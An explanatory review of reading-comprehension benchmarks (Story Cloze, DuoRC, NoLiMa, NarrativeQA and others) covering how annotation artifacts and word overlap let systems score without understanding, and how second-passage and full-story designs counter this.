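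Kaushik and Lipton also report that a system did about as well with only the last of the twenty sentences as with all of them. For missing names, it got 22.8% right with the last sentence and 22.6% with the full passage. This evidence is less convincing because the system was so weak that it may not have been able to use a longer passage. The stronger system in the table gained 24 points from the story, so the earlier sentences may well contain useful information.

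In bAbI, whose stories a program writes, the passage-only system answered more than half of the questions correctly on 14 of the 20 tasks, and it reached 86% on one of them. The stories use a narrow set of sentence patterns, which probably makes some answers much more likely than others. On another task, a system given only the question scored 91%, compared with 93% for one given both the question and the passage.

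SQuAD did very well on this check, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. A year earlier, Jia and Liang had shown that SQuAD systems were easy to mislead. Both results can be true because a system that relies on matching words between the question and the passage fails when either is missing. A test can therefore pass the question-only and passage-only checks and still reward word matching.

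### Story Cloze and its endings

Story Cloze was itself meant to replace a test with a shortcut. In the earlier Narrative Cloze Test, a system had to guess the missing event in a chain such as "X threw, pulled X, told X". Researchers found that always guessing a common event like "X said" worked extremely well. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) replaced the chain with a four-sentence story and two possible endings for the system to choose between. In one story, Ramona is unhappy in her job, is refused a raise and sets up an interview elsewhere. The right ending is that she gets the new job at a higher salary, and the wrong one is that she no longer has any reason to change jobs.

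Mostafazadeh and colleagues had the same crowd worker write both endings for a story, so that differences between writers would not give the answer away. Each ending also had to make sense when read on its own, and other workers checked the results. People could answer every question, but the best of the first automatic systems got 59% right, where guessing would get 50%.

A year later, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, reached 72.4% accuracy on the Story Cloze Test with a classifier that didn't use the first four sentences of each story. It used the length of each ending, short sequences of words and parts of speech, and sequences of four characters. The best system at the time was 2.3 points ahead. They trained the classifier on the test's validation questions because the main training set contains complete stories and no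 wrong endings. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) notes that many other systems trained on the validation questions for the same reason.

The classifier worked because people write differently when they have to make a story go wrong. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Wrong endings used fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates", and they more often began with a name. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, also found that wrong endings contained more negations and mentioned pizza surprisingly often. They suggest that workers who needed a wrong object wrote down the first common thing that came to mind. Each difference is small, but a classifier can combine hundreds of them. Having the same person write both endings didn't remove these differences, because they came from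 the task.

Clearer instructions to writers may prevent some of this. Schwartz and colleagues ran their classifier on COPA, another test with two options, whose writers had been told to be brief and to avoid names and slang. It got 53.2% right, close to chance. But COPA is smaller, which may have made the differences harder to learn.

Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and compared two ways of producing wrong endings. In the first, workers wrote both endings as before, but had to keep them similar in length, subject and tone. In the second, workers received a complete story and changed its last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. They had to keep the length about the same and could not simply insert "not". A classifier that saw only the endings got 70.9% right with the first method and 69.5% with the second. Sharma and colleagues chose the second method and kept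 only stories on which three other people agreed about both endings.

On the revised test, the classifier that saw only the endings scored 64.4%, down from 71.5% on the original. The best system on the original test, which used the sequence of events and feelings in the story, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the endings-only classifier. People still answered every question correctly. The revision was only a partial fix, because that classifier still scored well above chance without using the story.

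### What a working shortcut proves

A shortcut that works on a test shows that a system can get some answers right without understanding the passage, but not that a particular system got its answers that way. On the Children's Book Test, a question-only system got 50.6% of the missing names right, and the same kind of system with the passage got 74.9%. The second system may have used the story for more than the extra 24 points, because it may also have used it to answer questions that the first one could guess. Similarly, the success of Schwartz and colleagues with endings alone did not prove that the leading Story Cloze system relied on them. The stronger evidence was that this system's score collapsed when the endings changed.

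To learn how a system reaches its answers, researchers therefore have to study that system, either by changing its input, as Jia and Liang did, or by analysing its mistakes. A system misled by a similar sentence relies on similarity to some extent, but it may do other things too. The conclusions also don't transfer to other systems. All the systems in these experiments are much older than today's language models, which may have other shortcuts, such as remembering a famous book from their training data. The findings about the tests last longer, since SQuAD's questions still share as many words with their passages as they did in 2016.

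## How does a second telling of the story defeat word matching?

The second-passage design removes the main cause of word overlap, which is that the question writers have just read the passage. It needs two texts that tell the same story in the words of different authors, and it works in four steps:

1. Question writers read one of the texts and write questions about it.
2. Other people receive the questions together with the other text, and answer from that text alone.
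3. Their answers become the reference answers.
4. The system receives the questions and the text that the answerers used. It never sees the text that the questions came from.

Whoever wrote the second telling didn't know the questions, so any words it shares with them are coincidental or have no usual alternative. Names tend to stay the same between tellings, but verbs, descriptions and sentence structure often change. The system therefore has to recognise an event from a different description of it. However, two people retelling a story leave out different things, so some questions have no answer in the second telling, or a different one.

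### Earlier tests with separate sources

*Who did What* (Onishi, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presents over 200,000 fill-the-blank questions built from pairs of news reports. A program takes the first sentence of one report and deletes a person's name, along with any description attached to it. It then finds another report, published within two weeks, that mentions the same person. The system reads this second report and chooses the missing person from two to five names in it. In one question, the manager of Tottenham, a football club, will let somebody leave if "the Bulgaria striker" is unhappy. The passage mentions reports linking Dimitar Berbatov with a move, and the other candidate is his teammate Robbie Keane.

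Using two reports was not enough to prevent word matching, because the search picks the report most similar to the question, so the two still share words. Onishi and colleagues discarded any report with a sentence that shared more than 78% of its words with the question, or that repeated the five words on either side of the blank. They also found shortcuts unrelated to wording. Choosing the person mentioned most often in the passage gave the right answer 61% of the time, against 32% for guessing. They removed half of the questions to bring this rule and three similar ones down to chance.

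A rule based on word overlap still got 47% of the remaining questions right, while the best neural network got 65% and people answered 84 of 100 correctly. The same network had scored 73% on the CNN test, whose questions come from an article's own summary. Who-did-What uses both a second report and filters, so either or both could explain the lower score.

NewsQA's question writers saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, and a different group answered from the full text. To find out whether this reduced word matching, *NewsQA* tested a rule that adds up the words a question shares with each sentence, gives rare words more weight, and picks the sentence with the highest total. The rule found the sentence with the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD's questions and 35.4% of NewsQA's. SQuAD's passages are much shorter, so *NewsQA* also tested the rule on SQuAD paragraphs joined into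 passages averaging 40 sentences, where it still succeeded 71.0% of the time.

A hand analysis of 1,000 questions each from NewsQA and SQuAD shows a much smaller difference between the tests than the word-matching rule does. Matching words was enough for 32.7% of the NewsQA questions and 39.8% of the SQuAD ones. The rule probably does worse on NewsQA because a news article repeats the same names and words throughout, so it often picks the wrong sentence even when a question closely resembles the right one. Questions that aren't written from the article itself may also have no answer there, as the answerers agreed was true of 9.5% of NewsQA questions.

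*MovieQA* (Tapaswi, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to stories. People wrote 14,944 multiple-choice questions about 408 films while reading the plots on Wikipedia. A system can answer from the plot, the subtitles, the script, or a transcript of the audio description that some films have for blind viewers. It can also use video clips. Each question has five options, so guessing would earn 20%. The table gives the accuracy of a word-matching rule and of a memory network, a neural network that learns which sentences to combine for an answer.

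| Text given to the system | Average sentences per film | Word matching | Memory network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia plot | 35 | 47.6% | 40.6% |
| Audio description | 636 | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Subtitles | 1,558 | 24.5% | 38.0% |
| Script | 2,877 | 24.6% | 42.3% |

In MovieQA, word matching does reasonably well on the plots, which the question writers used, and little better than guessing on the other texts. The memory network did about as well with scripts as with plots, so the other texts do contain usable information. But a script has about eighty times as many sentences as a plot, which gives word matching more chances to pick the wrong one. Subtitles also don't show who is speaking. MovieQA's results therefore don't show how much of word matching's drop in accuracy comes from the change in wording.

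### How DuoRC pairs two plots of one film

For DuoRC, Saha and colleagues used two texts of the same kind. They started with 40,000 films listed on IMDb, the film database, and kept the 7,680 that had a plot description of more than 100 words on both Wikipedia and IMDb. The IMDb plots are on average more than 50% longer than the Wikipedia ones, and a film's two plots share an average of 26% of their combined vocabulary.

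Saha and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. First, 2,559 workers wrote questions and answers from the Wikipedia plots. Two to three weeks later, 8,021 workers answered the same questions from the IMDb plots. Only 703 people took part in both stages. In the second stage, workers could copy a span of the plot, write their own answer or mark the question as unanswerable. The instructions allowed them to use general knowledge but not personal knowledge of the film.

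This produced two sets of items:

- **SelfRC** pairs each question with the Wikipedia plot it came from. It has 85,773 items.
- **ParaphraseRC** pairs the same questions with the IMDb plot. It has 100,316 items, because the Wikipedia plots of a film and its remake were nearly the same and one set of questions served both, while the IMDb plots were different.

SelfRC is a control that the earlier tests lacked in this form. It has the same questions as ParaphraseRC, and both use prose descriptions of the plot as passages, so researchers can compare a system's scores with and without the change of text.

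### Who gives Cole a handgun?

One question about the film *Twelve Monkeys* is "Who gives Cole a handgun?" Its content words are "gives", "Cole" and "handgun". In the Wikipedia plot, Jose, an acquaintance from Cole's own time, "gives Cole a handgun". That sentence contains all three words, so its word overlap with the question is 1. A program could find the answer by looking for these words and taking the nearest other name.

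In the IMDb plot, Jose approaches Cole with orders to complete his mission and "hands him a revolver". This sentence shares only "Cole" with the question, which gives an overlap of 0.33. To answer from it, a reader has to know that "hands" is a verb here meaning "gives", that a revolver is a handgun, and that "him" refers to Cole, all of which are easy for a person.

A word-matching program would also find a better match elsewhere in the IMDb plot. Another character, Jeffrey Goines, talks about how "Cole had given him the idea" of releasing a virus. If "given" and "gives" count as the same word, this sentence contains two of the question's three content words, and the program would probably answer "Jeffrey". The sentence most similar to the question is therefore misleading, even though nobody added it as a distraction.

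Other questions about the film, such as "Where did Cole arrive in 1990?" (Baltimore), can be answered from the Wikipedia plot but not from the IMDb plot. When asked beneath which city Cole lives in a shelter, the IMDb group still answered "Philadelphia", although in their text he only travels there. Saha and colleagues call this educated guesswork. Guessing this way is reasonable, but it is a different ability from recognising the same fact in other words.

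### What changed between the two sets

To compare the sets, Saha and colleagues used a program to extract what they call entities (names, noun phrases and verb phrases) from the questions, answers and plots. They made the same measurements for NarrativeQA's summary setting, where the questions come from the passage itself.

| Measure | SelfRC | ParaphraseRC | NarrativeQA, summary setting |
|---|---|---|---|
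| Entities of both question and answer found in the passage | 58.8% | 12.3% | 59.4% |
| Entities of the question found in the passage | 63.4% | 47.1% | 61.8% |
| Longest series of the question's content words that also occurs in the passage, as a share of the question | 38% | 21% | 26% |
| Average distance between question and answer entities, in words | 13.4 | 45.3 | 24.9 |
| Fewest sentences that contain all the entities | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

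ParaphraseRC looks harder than SelfRC on all five measures. The most striking difference is in how often the passage contains both the question's and the answer's entities, which falls from 58.8% in SelfRC to 12.3% in ParaphraseRC. The wording of the questions explains only part of this drop, since the share of passages containing the question's entities falls much less, from 63.4% to 47.1%. (Saha and colleagues label this second measure "only" the question's entities, but it must include passages that contain both, because the two SelfRC figures add up to more than 100%.) When a SelfRC passage contains the question's entities, it nearly always contains the answer's too, but in ParaphraseRC this happens only about a quarter of the time. Much of the drop therefore comes from answers that the IMDb plot words differently or doesn't contain.

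Saha and colleagues used BiDAF, a 2016 neural network that answers by copying a span of the passage and was within 3–5% of the best system on SQuAD. It had an F1 of 50.6 on the full test set when trained and tested on SelfRC, and 16.3 when trained and tested on ParaphraseRC. A version that rephrased the copied span did worse, with 24.1 on SelfRC and 9.6 on ParaphraseRC. On just the questions whose answers are spans of the passage, BiDAF scored 57.5 on SelfRC and 26.3 on ParaphraseRC.

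The abstract of the DuoRC paper gives an F1 of 37.42 on DuoRC, against 86 on SQuAD. Zeng and colleagues repeat 37.42 in their survey as DuoRC's score. That score covers both sets of questions combined, including SelfRC, where systems answer from the text the questions were written about. The same system scored 24.25 on ParaphraseRC, which is the score that applies to the second-passage design. The table below gives the full-test F1 for each combination of training and test questions.

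| Trained on | Tested on SelfRC | Tested on ParaphraseRC | Tested on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfRC | 50.56 | 22.70 | 35.01 |
| ParaphraseRC | 40.16 | 17.13 | 27.31 |
| Both | 54.04 | 24.25 | 37.42 |

(The 17.13 is for the same combination as the 16.3 above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) BiDAF did better on ParaphraseRC after training on SelfRC than after training on ParaphraseRC itself. Saha and colleagues think that ParaphraseRC is harder to learn from. Another possible explanation is that its training answers contain more errors. In either case, training on reworded stories did not teach BiDAF to handle changes of wording.

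### Longer plots or different words?

The IMDb plots are longer, which might explain the drop, as it could in MovieQA. Saha and colleagues checked this in two ways. In a realistic version, a program replaced pronouns with the names they referred to, then kept only the sentences that matched at least half of the question's content words, or at least 30% if no sentence reached half. Synonyms and closely related words counted as matches. This left about half of each plot, which still contained the answer for 85% of the questions whose answer was a span. F1 on the full ParaphraseRC test rose from 16.3 to 21.5.

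The gain indicates that a second telling does not defeat every kind of matching. A program that can match synonyms and resolve pronouns, which plain word matching does not require, recovers part of the lost overlap and could answer the handgun question.

In the other check, an oracle, Saha and colleagues used the known answer to cut out a stretch of the IMDb plot about as long as a Wikipedia plot, with the answer at a random position. On questions whose answer is a span, F1 was only 4.3 points higher than with the realistic selection. Length therefore explains little of the drop, since BiDAF still scored far below its SelfRC result on passages that were no longer than SelfRC's and always contained the answer.

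### How much of the drop is a different story?

The two plots also differ in content, which is a more serious rival explanation. The answerers marked 13% of the ParaphraseRC cases as unanswerable. Only 40.7% of the questions had the same answer in both plots. About 21% had answers that partly overlapped, such as "using his wife's gun" and "with Dana's handgun", and 37.8% had answers with no words in common.

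Changed content may well account for ten points of BiDAF's drop, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. This rough estimate assumes that the test questions divide in the same way as the whole collection. If BiDAF scored zero on every question whose two answers had no word in common, including the unanswerable ones, its average on the rest would be 16.3 ÷ 0.622 = 26.3, about half its SelfRC score of 50.6. If it scored zero on every question without identical answers, its average on the rest would be 16.3 ÷ 0.407 = 40.1, still about ten points below its SelfRC score. Questions with identical answers are probably easier than average, so a fair comparison would show a larger gap.

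A different answer can be acceptable, because the system reads the IMDb plot and the reference answer also comes from it. But some reference answers are wrong. In the western *Pale Rider*, thugs who work for the mine owner Coy LaHood attack a camp of small miners led by Hull Barret. "Who is the leader of the miners?" has the reference answer "Hull Barret" in SelfRC and "Coy LaHood" in ParaphraseRC. The ParaphraseRC answerer also wrote "Megan's dog and cattle" when asked whom the gunman Stockburn and his men shoot, although in the IMDb plot they kill a man named Spider. A system that answered either ParaphraseRC question correctly would get no marks.

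The procedure may have encouraged such mistakes. Saha and colleagues divided the IMDb plots into segments so that workers would not have to read long texts, and posted each question with each segment as a separate job. A worker could therefore answer a question after reading only part of the story, without knowing whether another part contradicted the answer. Systems, however, received the whole plot.

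Saha and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the two groups' answers differed or the IMDb group had found no answer. Answers were missing mainly because the IMDb plot lacked the information. Other unanswered questions required a guess, general knowledge or facts about the film that aren't part of its plot, such as which character Julia Roberts plays. Where both groups had answered, the differences came from paraphrases, open questions such as "why" and "how" questions, alternative spellings of a name, and different answers that were both valid. In one case, one group answered that Jane works at "Bloomberg" and the other that she works in "New York City".

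DuoRC has no human score, so we don't know how closely a careful person who had read the whole IMDb plot would match the reference answers. Given the errors, the match might not be very close. People reached an F1 of 69.4 on NewsQA, whose answers come from a single article. The figure could be lower on ParaphraseRC, so no system could close the whole gap between 24.25 and 100. Comparing the ParaphraseRC score with the SelfRC score is safer than relying on it alone, although the quality of the answers may also differ between the two.

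### DuoRC in later evaluations

DuoRC came out just as researchers began to build question-answering systems on networks already trained on large amounts of text, such as BERT. Two collections of tests from 2019 included it, and their results were very different.

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which systems trained on six question-answering tests and were then tested on twelve others. One of the twelve was ParaphraseRC, without the unanswerable questions and those whose answer was not a span, and with passages cut to their first 800 tokens. Without training on DuoRC, the organisers' own system, based on the larger version of BERT, had an F1 of 55.1 on these questions, and the winning system reached 66.6. In 2018, BiDAF had scored 39.3 on the questions with spans for answers, after training on both DuoRC sets. The selection of questions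 isn't the same, so the figures don't measure progress exactly. All systems in the competition answered the same questions, and their scores ranged from 49.6 to 66.6.

The winner's 66.6 was the third-lowest of its twelve scores, but the competition provides little evidence that tests are generally harder when their questions are written independently of the passage. Fisch and colleagues grouped the twelve tests by this property, and the winner averaged 73.0 on the five tests with independently written questions and 72.2 on the other seven. The tests also differ in many other ways. For example, one of the five has passages averaging only 30 tokens, and the winner scored 89.0 on it.

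*ORB* (Dua, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2019) is a server that evaluates a single system on several reading comprehension tests. It includes DuoRC because a system can't rely only on matching words there. It keeps DuoRC's free-form answers, and the passages average 1,114 tokens. A BERT-based system trained on all the tests together had an F1 of 31.7 on DuoRC. Dua and colleagues describe its results as poor on all the tests, so the low score is not specific to DuoRC. When a program made small changes to the wording of the questions, such as turning "What did" into "What'd", F1 on the development questions fell from 34.3 to 28.9, so the system was sensitive to the wording of the question as well as that of the passage.

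Two DuoRC scores from the same year are 66.6 and 31.7. A DuoRC score means little unless we know which questions the model answered, how much of the plot it was given and what training it had.

More recently, DuoRC has become training material for language models. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) lists more than a dozen training tasks made from it, including answering the questions, writing new ones and guessing a film's title from its plot. A model trained on these items may have seen both plots of a film together with the answers, so a high score would no longer be good evidence of reading, even though the second passage still protects against word matching.

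### NoLiMa: removing shared words from long texts

The same problem reappeared in tests of long context windows. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers insert a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask the model about it. The question usually repeats the needle's words, so the model can find the needle by matching words. In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the question's words also occurred in the relevant text. The share was 91% for the original needle test, 97% for one set of questions about long documents, and 7% for their own test.

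NoLiMa defeats word matching without a second telling. The model has to supply the fact that links each needle to its question. One needle is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" The only link is that the opera house is in Dresden. Modarressi and colleagues call this a one-hop question. In the two-hop version, the question is about the state of Saxony, so the model also has to know that Dresden is in Saxony. Other needles rely on everyday knowledge. In one, Yuki has been vegan for years, and the question is which character can't eat fish.

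Modarressi and colleagues constructed the test as follows:

1. They took short extracts from ten books and joined them at random, so that a model couldn't rely on having memorised a book.
2. They removed words that closely resembled those in the questions.
3. A language model searched the text in small pieces for anything else that might answer a question, and one of the researchers checked what it flagged.
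4. They placed each needle at 26 points in the text and repeated this with five different texts and 58 pairs of needle and question. That makes 7,540 trials for each length of text.

NoLiMa also gives each model a base score, its accuracy on texts of at most 1,000 tokens. A model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is will fail at this length too. Because the question, the needle and the answer stay the same as the surrounding text grows, a drop below the base score on longer texts reflects the length and not a lack of knowledge. DuoRC has no comparable safeguard. A system may fail a ParaphraseRC question because of the wording, a missing fact or a faulty reference answer.

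Modarressi and colleagues tested twelve models whose developers reported context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens of context, ten of them scored half their base score or less. GPT-4o, the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 97.3% to 42.7%. These figures describe models from 2024, and there are much stronger ones now.

The more lasting result comes from an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B that restored shared words. In the "direct" version, the question names the Semper Opera House. In another version, the question stays the same but comes with four names to choose from, including Yuki's. The table shows accuracy by length of text.

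| Length of text | Two-hop | Two-hop, with four names | One-hop | One-hop, with four names | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 57.4% | 96.3% | 84.1% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 42.7% | 94.6% | 73.2% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| 32,000 tokens | 25.9% | 87.2% | 56.2% | 93.1% | 98.5% |

Guessing among four names would score 25%, which can't explain the increase from 25.9% to 87.2%. The model still has to infer that someone who lives next to the opera house has been to Saxony, but it can search the text for the four names and compare what it finds. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the relevant sentence rather than drawing the conclusion from it.

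Modarressi and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier words of a text when it produces the next one. Attention is good at finding repeated words, but when there are none, its signal weakens as the text grows. Two other results fit this explanation. Models had more trouble using needles in which the person's name came last, as in a sentence that begins with the opera house and ends with Yuki. In such a sentence, the model reads the building's name before it reaches the person's. On two-hop questions, placing the needle near the end of the text helped little, because the total length mattered more than the distance to the needle. The explanation remains a hypothesis, since Modarressi and colleagues did not examine the models' inner workings.

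Shared words can also mislead. GPT-4o stayed above 85% of its base score on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but only up to 1,000 tokens when Modarressi and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence containing the question's keyword. Jia and Liang had similarly lowered the scores of SQuAD systems by adding a misleading sentence to much shorter passages.

Having the model reason step by step before answering helped only partly. At 32,000 tokens, it raised Llama's accuracy from 56.2% to 60.6% on one-hop questions and from 25.9% to 34.3% on two-hop ones. On the ten hardest pairs, OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 99.9% in short texts and 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Reasoning helps with questions that can be divided into smaller ones, but the question about Dresden contains only one clue, and the model still has to find the sentence that clue refers to.

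NoLiMa is a narrower test of story reading than DuoRC. The text around the needle is a random mixture of extracts, so there is no plot to follow, and the answer is always in one sentence. A model could score 100% without being able to say what happens in a novel. NoLiMa does isolate one skill that reading a novel requires, noticing a relevant sentence that doesn't resemble the question.

### Follow-ups in 2026

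Small models still have the problem. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens to 17.2% with 32,000, and the smaller Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's method adjusts how the model represents the positions of words, depending on the question. It raised the scores at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% and 8.3% respectively, so most of the difficulty remained.

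*UNREAL* (2026) tested whether irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles the question. The model always received the chunk with the answer, along with others that were either random or found by a search for text similar to the question. The chunks from the search lowered the NoLiMa score more than the same number of random ones, and the gap grew with the number of chunks. This matters for the retrieve-then-read systems that many people use on long books. Even when the search finds the right chunk, the others it returns are also similar to the question, so they are more likely than random text to distract the model.

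*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extends NoLiMa's texts to a million characters, numbers the lines, and requires the model to cite the lines that support its answer. A model that names the right character but cites the wrong line gets credit for the answer but fails the stricter combined score. The paper evaluates newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

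Some trials used two planted sentences instead of one, and the models often cited only part of the evidence. In others, the added sentence contradicted general knowledge, and more of the correct answers came without the correct evidence. Fiction often contradicts general knowledge, and a test that scores only the answer can't show whether a model followed the text or reached the answer some other way.

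## What does NarrativeQA add by requiring the whole book?

DuoRC pairs two plot descriptions, each a page or two long. NarrativeQA's full-story setting uses a plot summary and the novel or film script itself, which is on average almost ninety times as long and includes all the scenes and minor characters that the summary leaves out. As in DuoRC, the questions are written from one text and answered from the other, so the system has to find answers in the full work to questions that people wrote from the summary.

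### Writing questions from a summary

Kočiský and colleagues took the books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books, and the film scripts from several websites. They report 1,567 stories, but their breakdown of 783 books and 789 scripts adds up to 1,572, and later papers use both figures. The dataset has 46,765 questions, about 30 for each story. Of the 1,572 stories, 1,102 are for training systems, 115 for adjusting them and 355 for the final test. No story is in more than one group, so a system can't learn about a test story from its training questions.

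Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote ten question-answer pairs from a summary. They never saw the full story, so they could not build a question around a single sentence of it. The instructions asked them to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary. They had to ask specific questions about characters, events and reasons, and to avoid yes/no questions and questions about the author or the actors. They also had to use their own words, and the website blocked copying. The answers are short, averaging 4.7 tokens.

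Workers then received the questions with the summary, judged whether each one was answerable and, if so, wrote a second reference answer. They rejected only 2.3% of the questions.

Both reference answers to each NarrativeQA question come from the summary, and nobody checked them against the full story, whereas DuoRC's second set of answers came from people who had read the second text. Facts are less likely to be missing from the story than in DuoRC, because the summary describes the same text that the system reads. But if the summary writer made a mistake, the reference answer may repeat it. Bonomo and colleagues later found enough faulty questions and messy story texts to justify a corrected subset.

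### From 650 words to 60,000 tokens

In the summary setting, NarrativeQA resembles earlier tests, since the system reads the short text that the questions were based on. Kočiský and colleagues argue that this setting is still harder than a test on news or Wikipedia paragraphs, because a plot summary has more characters and a more complicated order of events.

Answering questions from the full story is a different task from answering them from its summary. The test stories average 57,780 tokens, against 654 for their summaries. The story average combines books and film scripts. According to *A Human-Inspired Reading Agent with Gist Memory of Very Long Contexts* (2024), the test books average 70,619 words, with a maximum of 343,910, while the film scripts average 29,963.

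The neural networks of 2017 read a text one word at a time, so a long novel would have taken hundreds of thousands of steps. Many also compared the question with every word of the text, which was impractical at this length. Systems therefore had to search the story for relevant passages first, and the question was of little use for finding them.

One question about the science fiction story *Armageddon 2419 A.D.* is "In what year did Rogers awaken from his deep slumber?" In the summary, Rogers "awakes in 2419". In the story, the narrator, Anthony Rogers, explains that he lived his first twenty-nine years between 1898 and 1927 and "the other fifty-two since 2419". He spent the centuries in between in suspended animation. The reader has to work out that he woke up when the second period began. The passage contains neither "awaken" nor "slumber", although it does mention his "long sleep". (A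 system that knew the title could also guess this answer.)

### A wound and a death far apart

Another of Kočiský and colleagues' examples, from the film *Jacob's Ladder*, is the question "What is the fatal injury that Jacob sustains which ultimately leads to his ..." The reference answer is "A bayonete [sic] stabbing to his gut". In the summary, an unseen attacker bayonets Jacob in the gut as he flees into the jungle, and army doctors later declare him dead. A system can read the whole summary at once, so it only has to connect these two sentences to answer the question.

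In the script, an attacker drives a bayonet into Jacob's stomach early in the story, and Jacob screams. The outcome comes only at the end, in a field hospital in Vietnam, where a doctor takes off his mask, shakes his head and says, "He's gone." The lines that Kočiský and colleagues quote from this scene don't mention the wound. To answer from the script, a reader has to:

1. find the hospital scene and understand that "He's gone" means that a man has died;
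2. work out that the man is Jacob;
3. go back through the story for an injury that could have killed him;
4. recognise the stabbing as that injury.

A program that searches for the question's words would struggle, because neither scene, as quoted, contains "fatal", "injury" or "death". Both contain "Jacob", but a main character's name occurs throughout a script. One search may also not be enough, since the reader knows what to look for in the early scenes only after finding the late one.

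The example is less demanding than it looks, however, because the question already reveals that an injury killed Jacob. A system that found only the stabbing could answer correctly without ever reaching the hospital scene. The distance between the two scenes matters only if the system has to decide which of several injuries was fatal.

The answer "He was stabbed in the stomach" would also be correct, but it would score zero because it shares no word with the reference answer.

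### The 2017 results

Kočiský and colleagues replaced the names in the stories with numbered markers and shuffled the markers, so that a system couldn't use what it had learned about particular names. For the full stories, their systems read only retrieved chunks. The table gives ROUGE-L on the test questions.

| System | Summary | Full story |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
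| Words of the text most similar to the question | 14.9 | 6.5 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Span-copying network | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Oracle (span most similar to the reference answer) | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| People who had read the summary | 57.0 | not measured |

The span-copying network was a simplified version of BiDAF, which Saha and colleagues later used on DuoRC. It was the best system on summaries, but on full stories it scored less than half as much as the network given no text. It did no better there than a rule that returns the words most similar to the question.

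The score of the Attention Sum Reader, which builds its answer from single words of the passage, fell less. At 14.0, it was still less than one point above the score of the network that saw no text, and giving the reader twenty chunks instead of ten didn't improve it. When systems had to rank all the answers for a story, the reader's mean reciprocal rank was 0.18, worse than the 0.20 of the network without text but better than the 0.13 of random ranking.

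Kočiský and colleagues list the human score of 57.0 beside the full-story results too, but it comes from people who had read the summary. Nobody measured how well people answer after reading the whole book or script. Kočiský and colleagues describe the task as straightforward for humans, yet they also report that even people have trouble finding the relevant passages if they don't know the story. Someone who had just read the script would probably answer most of the questions correctly, but might still have a ROUGE-L below 57, because they would tend to use the script's words, such as "stomach", while the reference answers follow the summary.

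### What caused the fall?

Four things could explain why the scores fell: the free answers, the different wording, the need to search, and the length of the text.

The questions and reference answers are the same in both settings, so the free-form answers can't explain the fall by themselves. Systems that copy spans can also handle these answers better than the 2017 results suggested. In *Extractive NarrativeQA with Heuristic Pre-Training* (2019), Frermann trained a span-copying system based on BERT. NarrativeQA doesn't mark where the answers are, so a program chose a span of the summary for each training question. It took an exact match of a reference answer if there was one, and otherwise a likely run of words from the sentences most similar to the question and its answers. The system scored 58.5 on summaries, slightly above the human score of 57.0 and close to the oracle's 59.9.

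On full stories, the same system scored 15.2. It picked the 100 sentences most relevant to the question, along with the two sentences before and after each, then copied a span from them. On summaries it scored about as high as copying could, but on full stories it beat a network that saw no text by only two points.

The oracle always knows the reference answer and so has no search problem, which makes its score a partial measure of the change in wording. The score fell from 59.9 on summaries to 49.9 on stories because the stories contain fewer of the words people used in their answers. The true effect of wording is probably larger, because a story has far more spans than a summary and is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Kočiský and colleagues note that short answers are often names of main characters, which are easy to find anywhere in a story.

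The oracle also doesn't measure the effect of the questions' wording. A retrieve-then-read system has to find the right scene from the question alone, and the question follows the summary's vocabulary. Kočiský and colleagues suspect that this hurt the span-copying network most. Their training procedure may have made the problem worse. They searched for relevant chunks with the answer during training but with the question during testing, so the network was trained on better chunks than it was tested on.

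### Better searching, 2020 and 2021

Mou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Frustratingly Hard Evidence Retrieval for QA Over Books*, treated the full-story setting as a search problem. They borrowed methods from open-domain question answering, in which a system looks for answers in a large collection such as Wikipedia, and reached a ROUGE-L of 22.4. The following year, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques*, extended this work. Their system answers a question in four steps:

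1. It cuts the story into passages of 200 tokens.
2. A word-matching formula selects the 32 passages most similar to the question.
3. A neural network, the ranker, picks the most promising of these.
4. A second network, the reader, writes an answer from the three or ten best passages.

Training the ranker was difficult because NarrativeQA has no labels showing which part of a story supports an answer. Mou and colleagues created approximate labels by searching twice, once with the question and once with the question and answer together. They treated a passage as evidence if it came up both times and contained words close to the answer. The reader was BART, a network already trained on large amounts of text to restore damaged passages. Before training it on questions, Mou and colleagues trained it to fill in missing words in the training books, so that it would adapt to the style of fiction.

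The table shows full-story ROUGE-L on the test questions.

| Year | System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Kočiský and colleagues, question only | 13.2 |
| 2017 | Kočiský and colleagues, best system with text | 14.0 |
| 2019 | Frermann | 15.2 |
| 2020 | Mou and colleagues | 22.4 |
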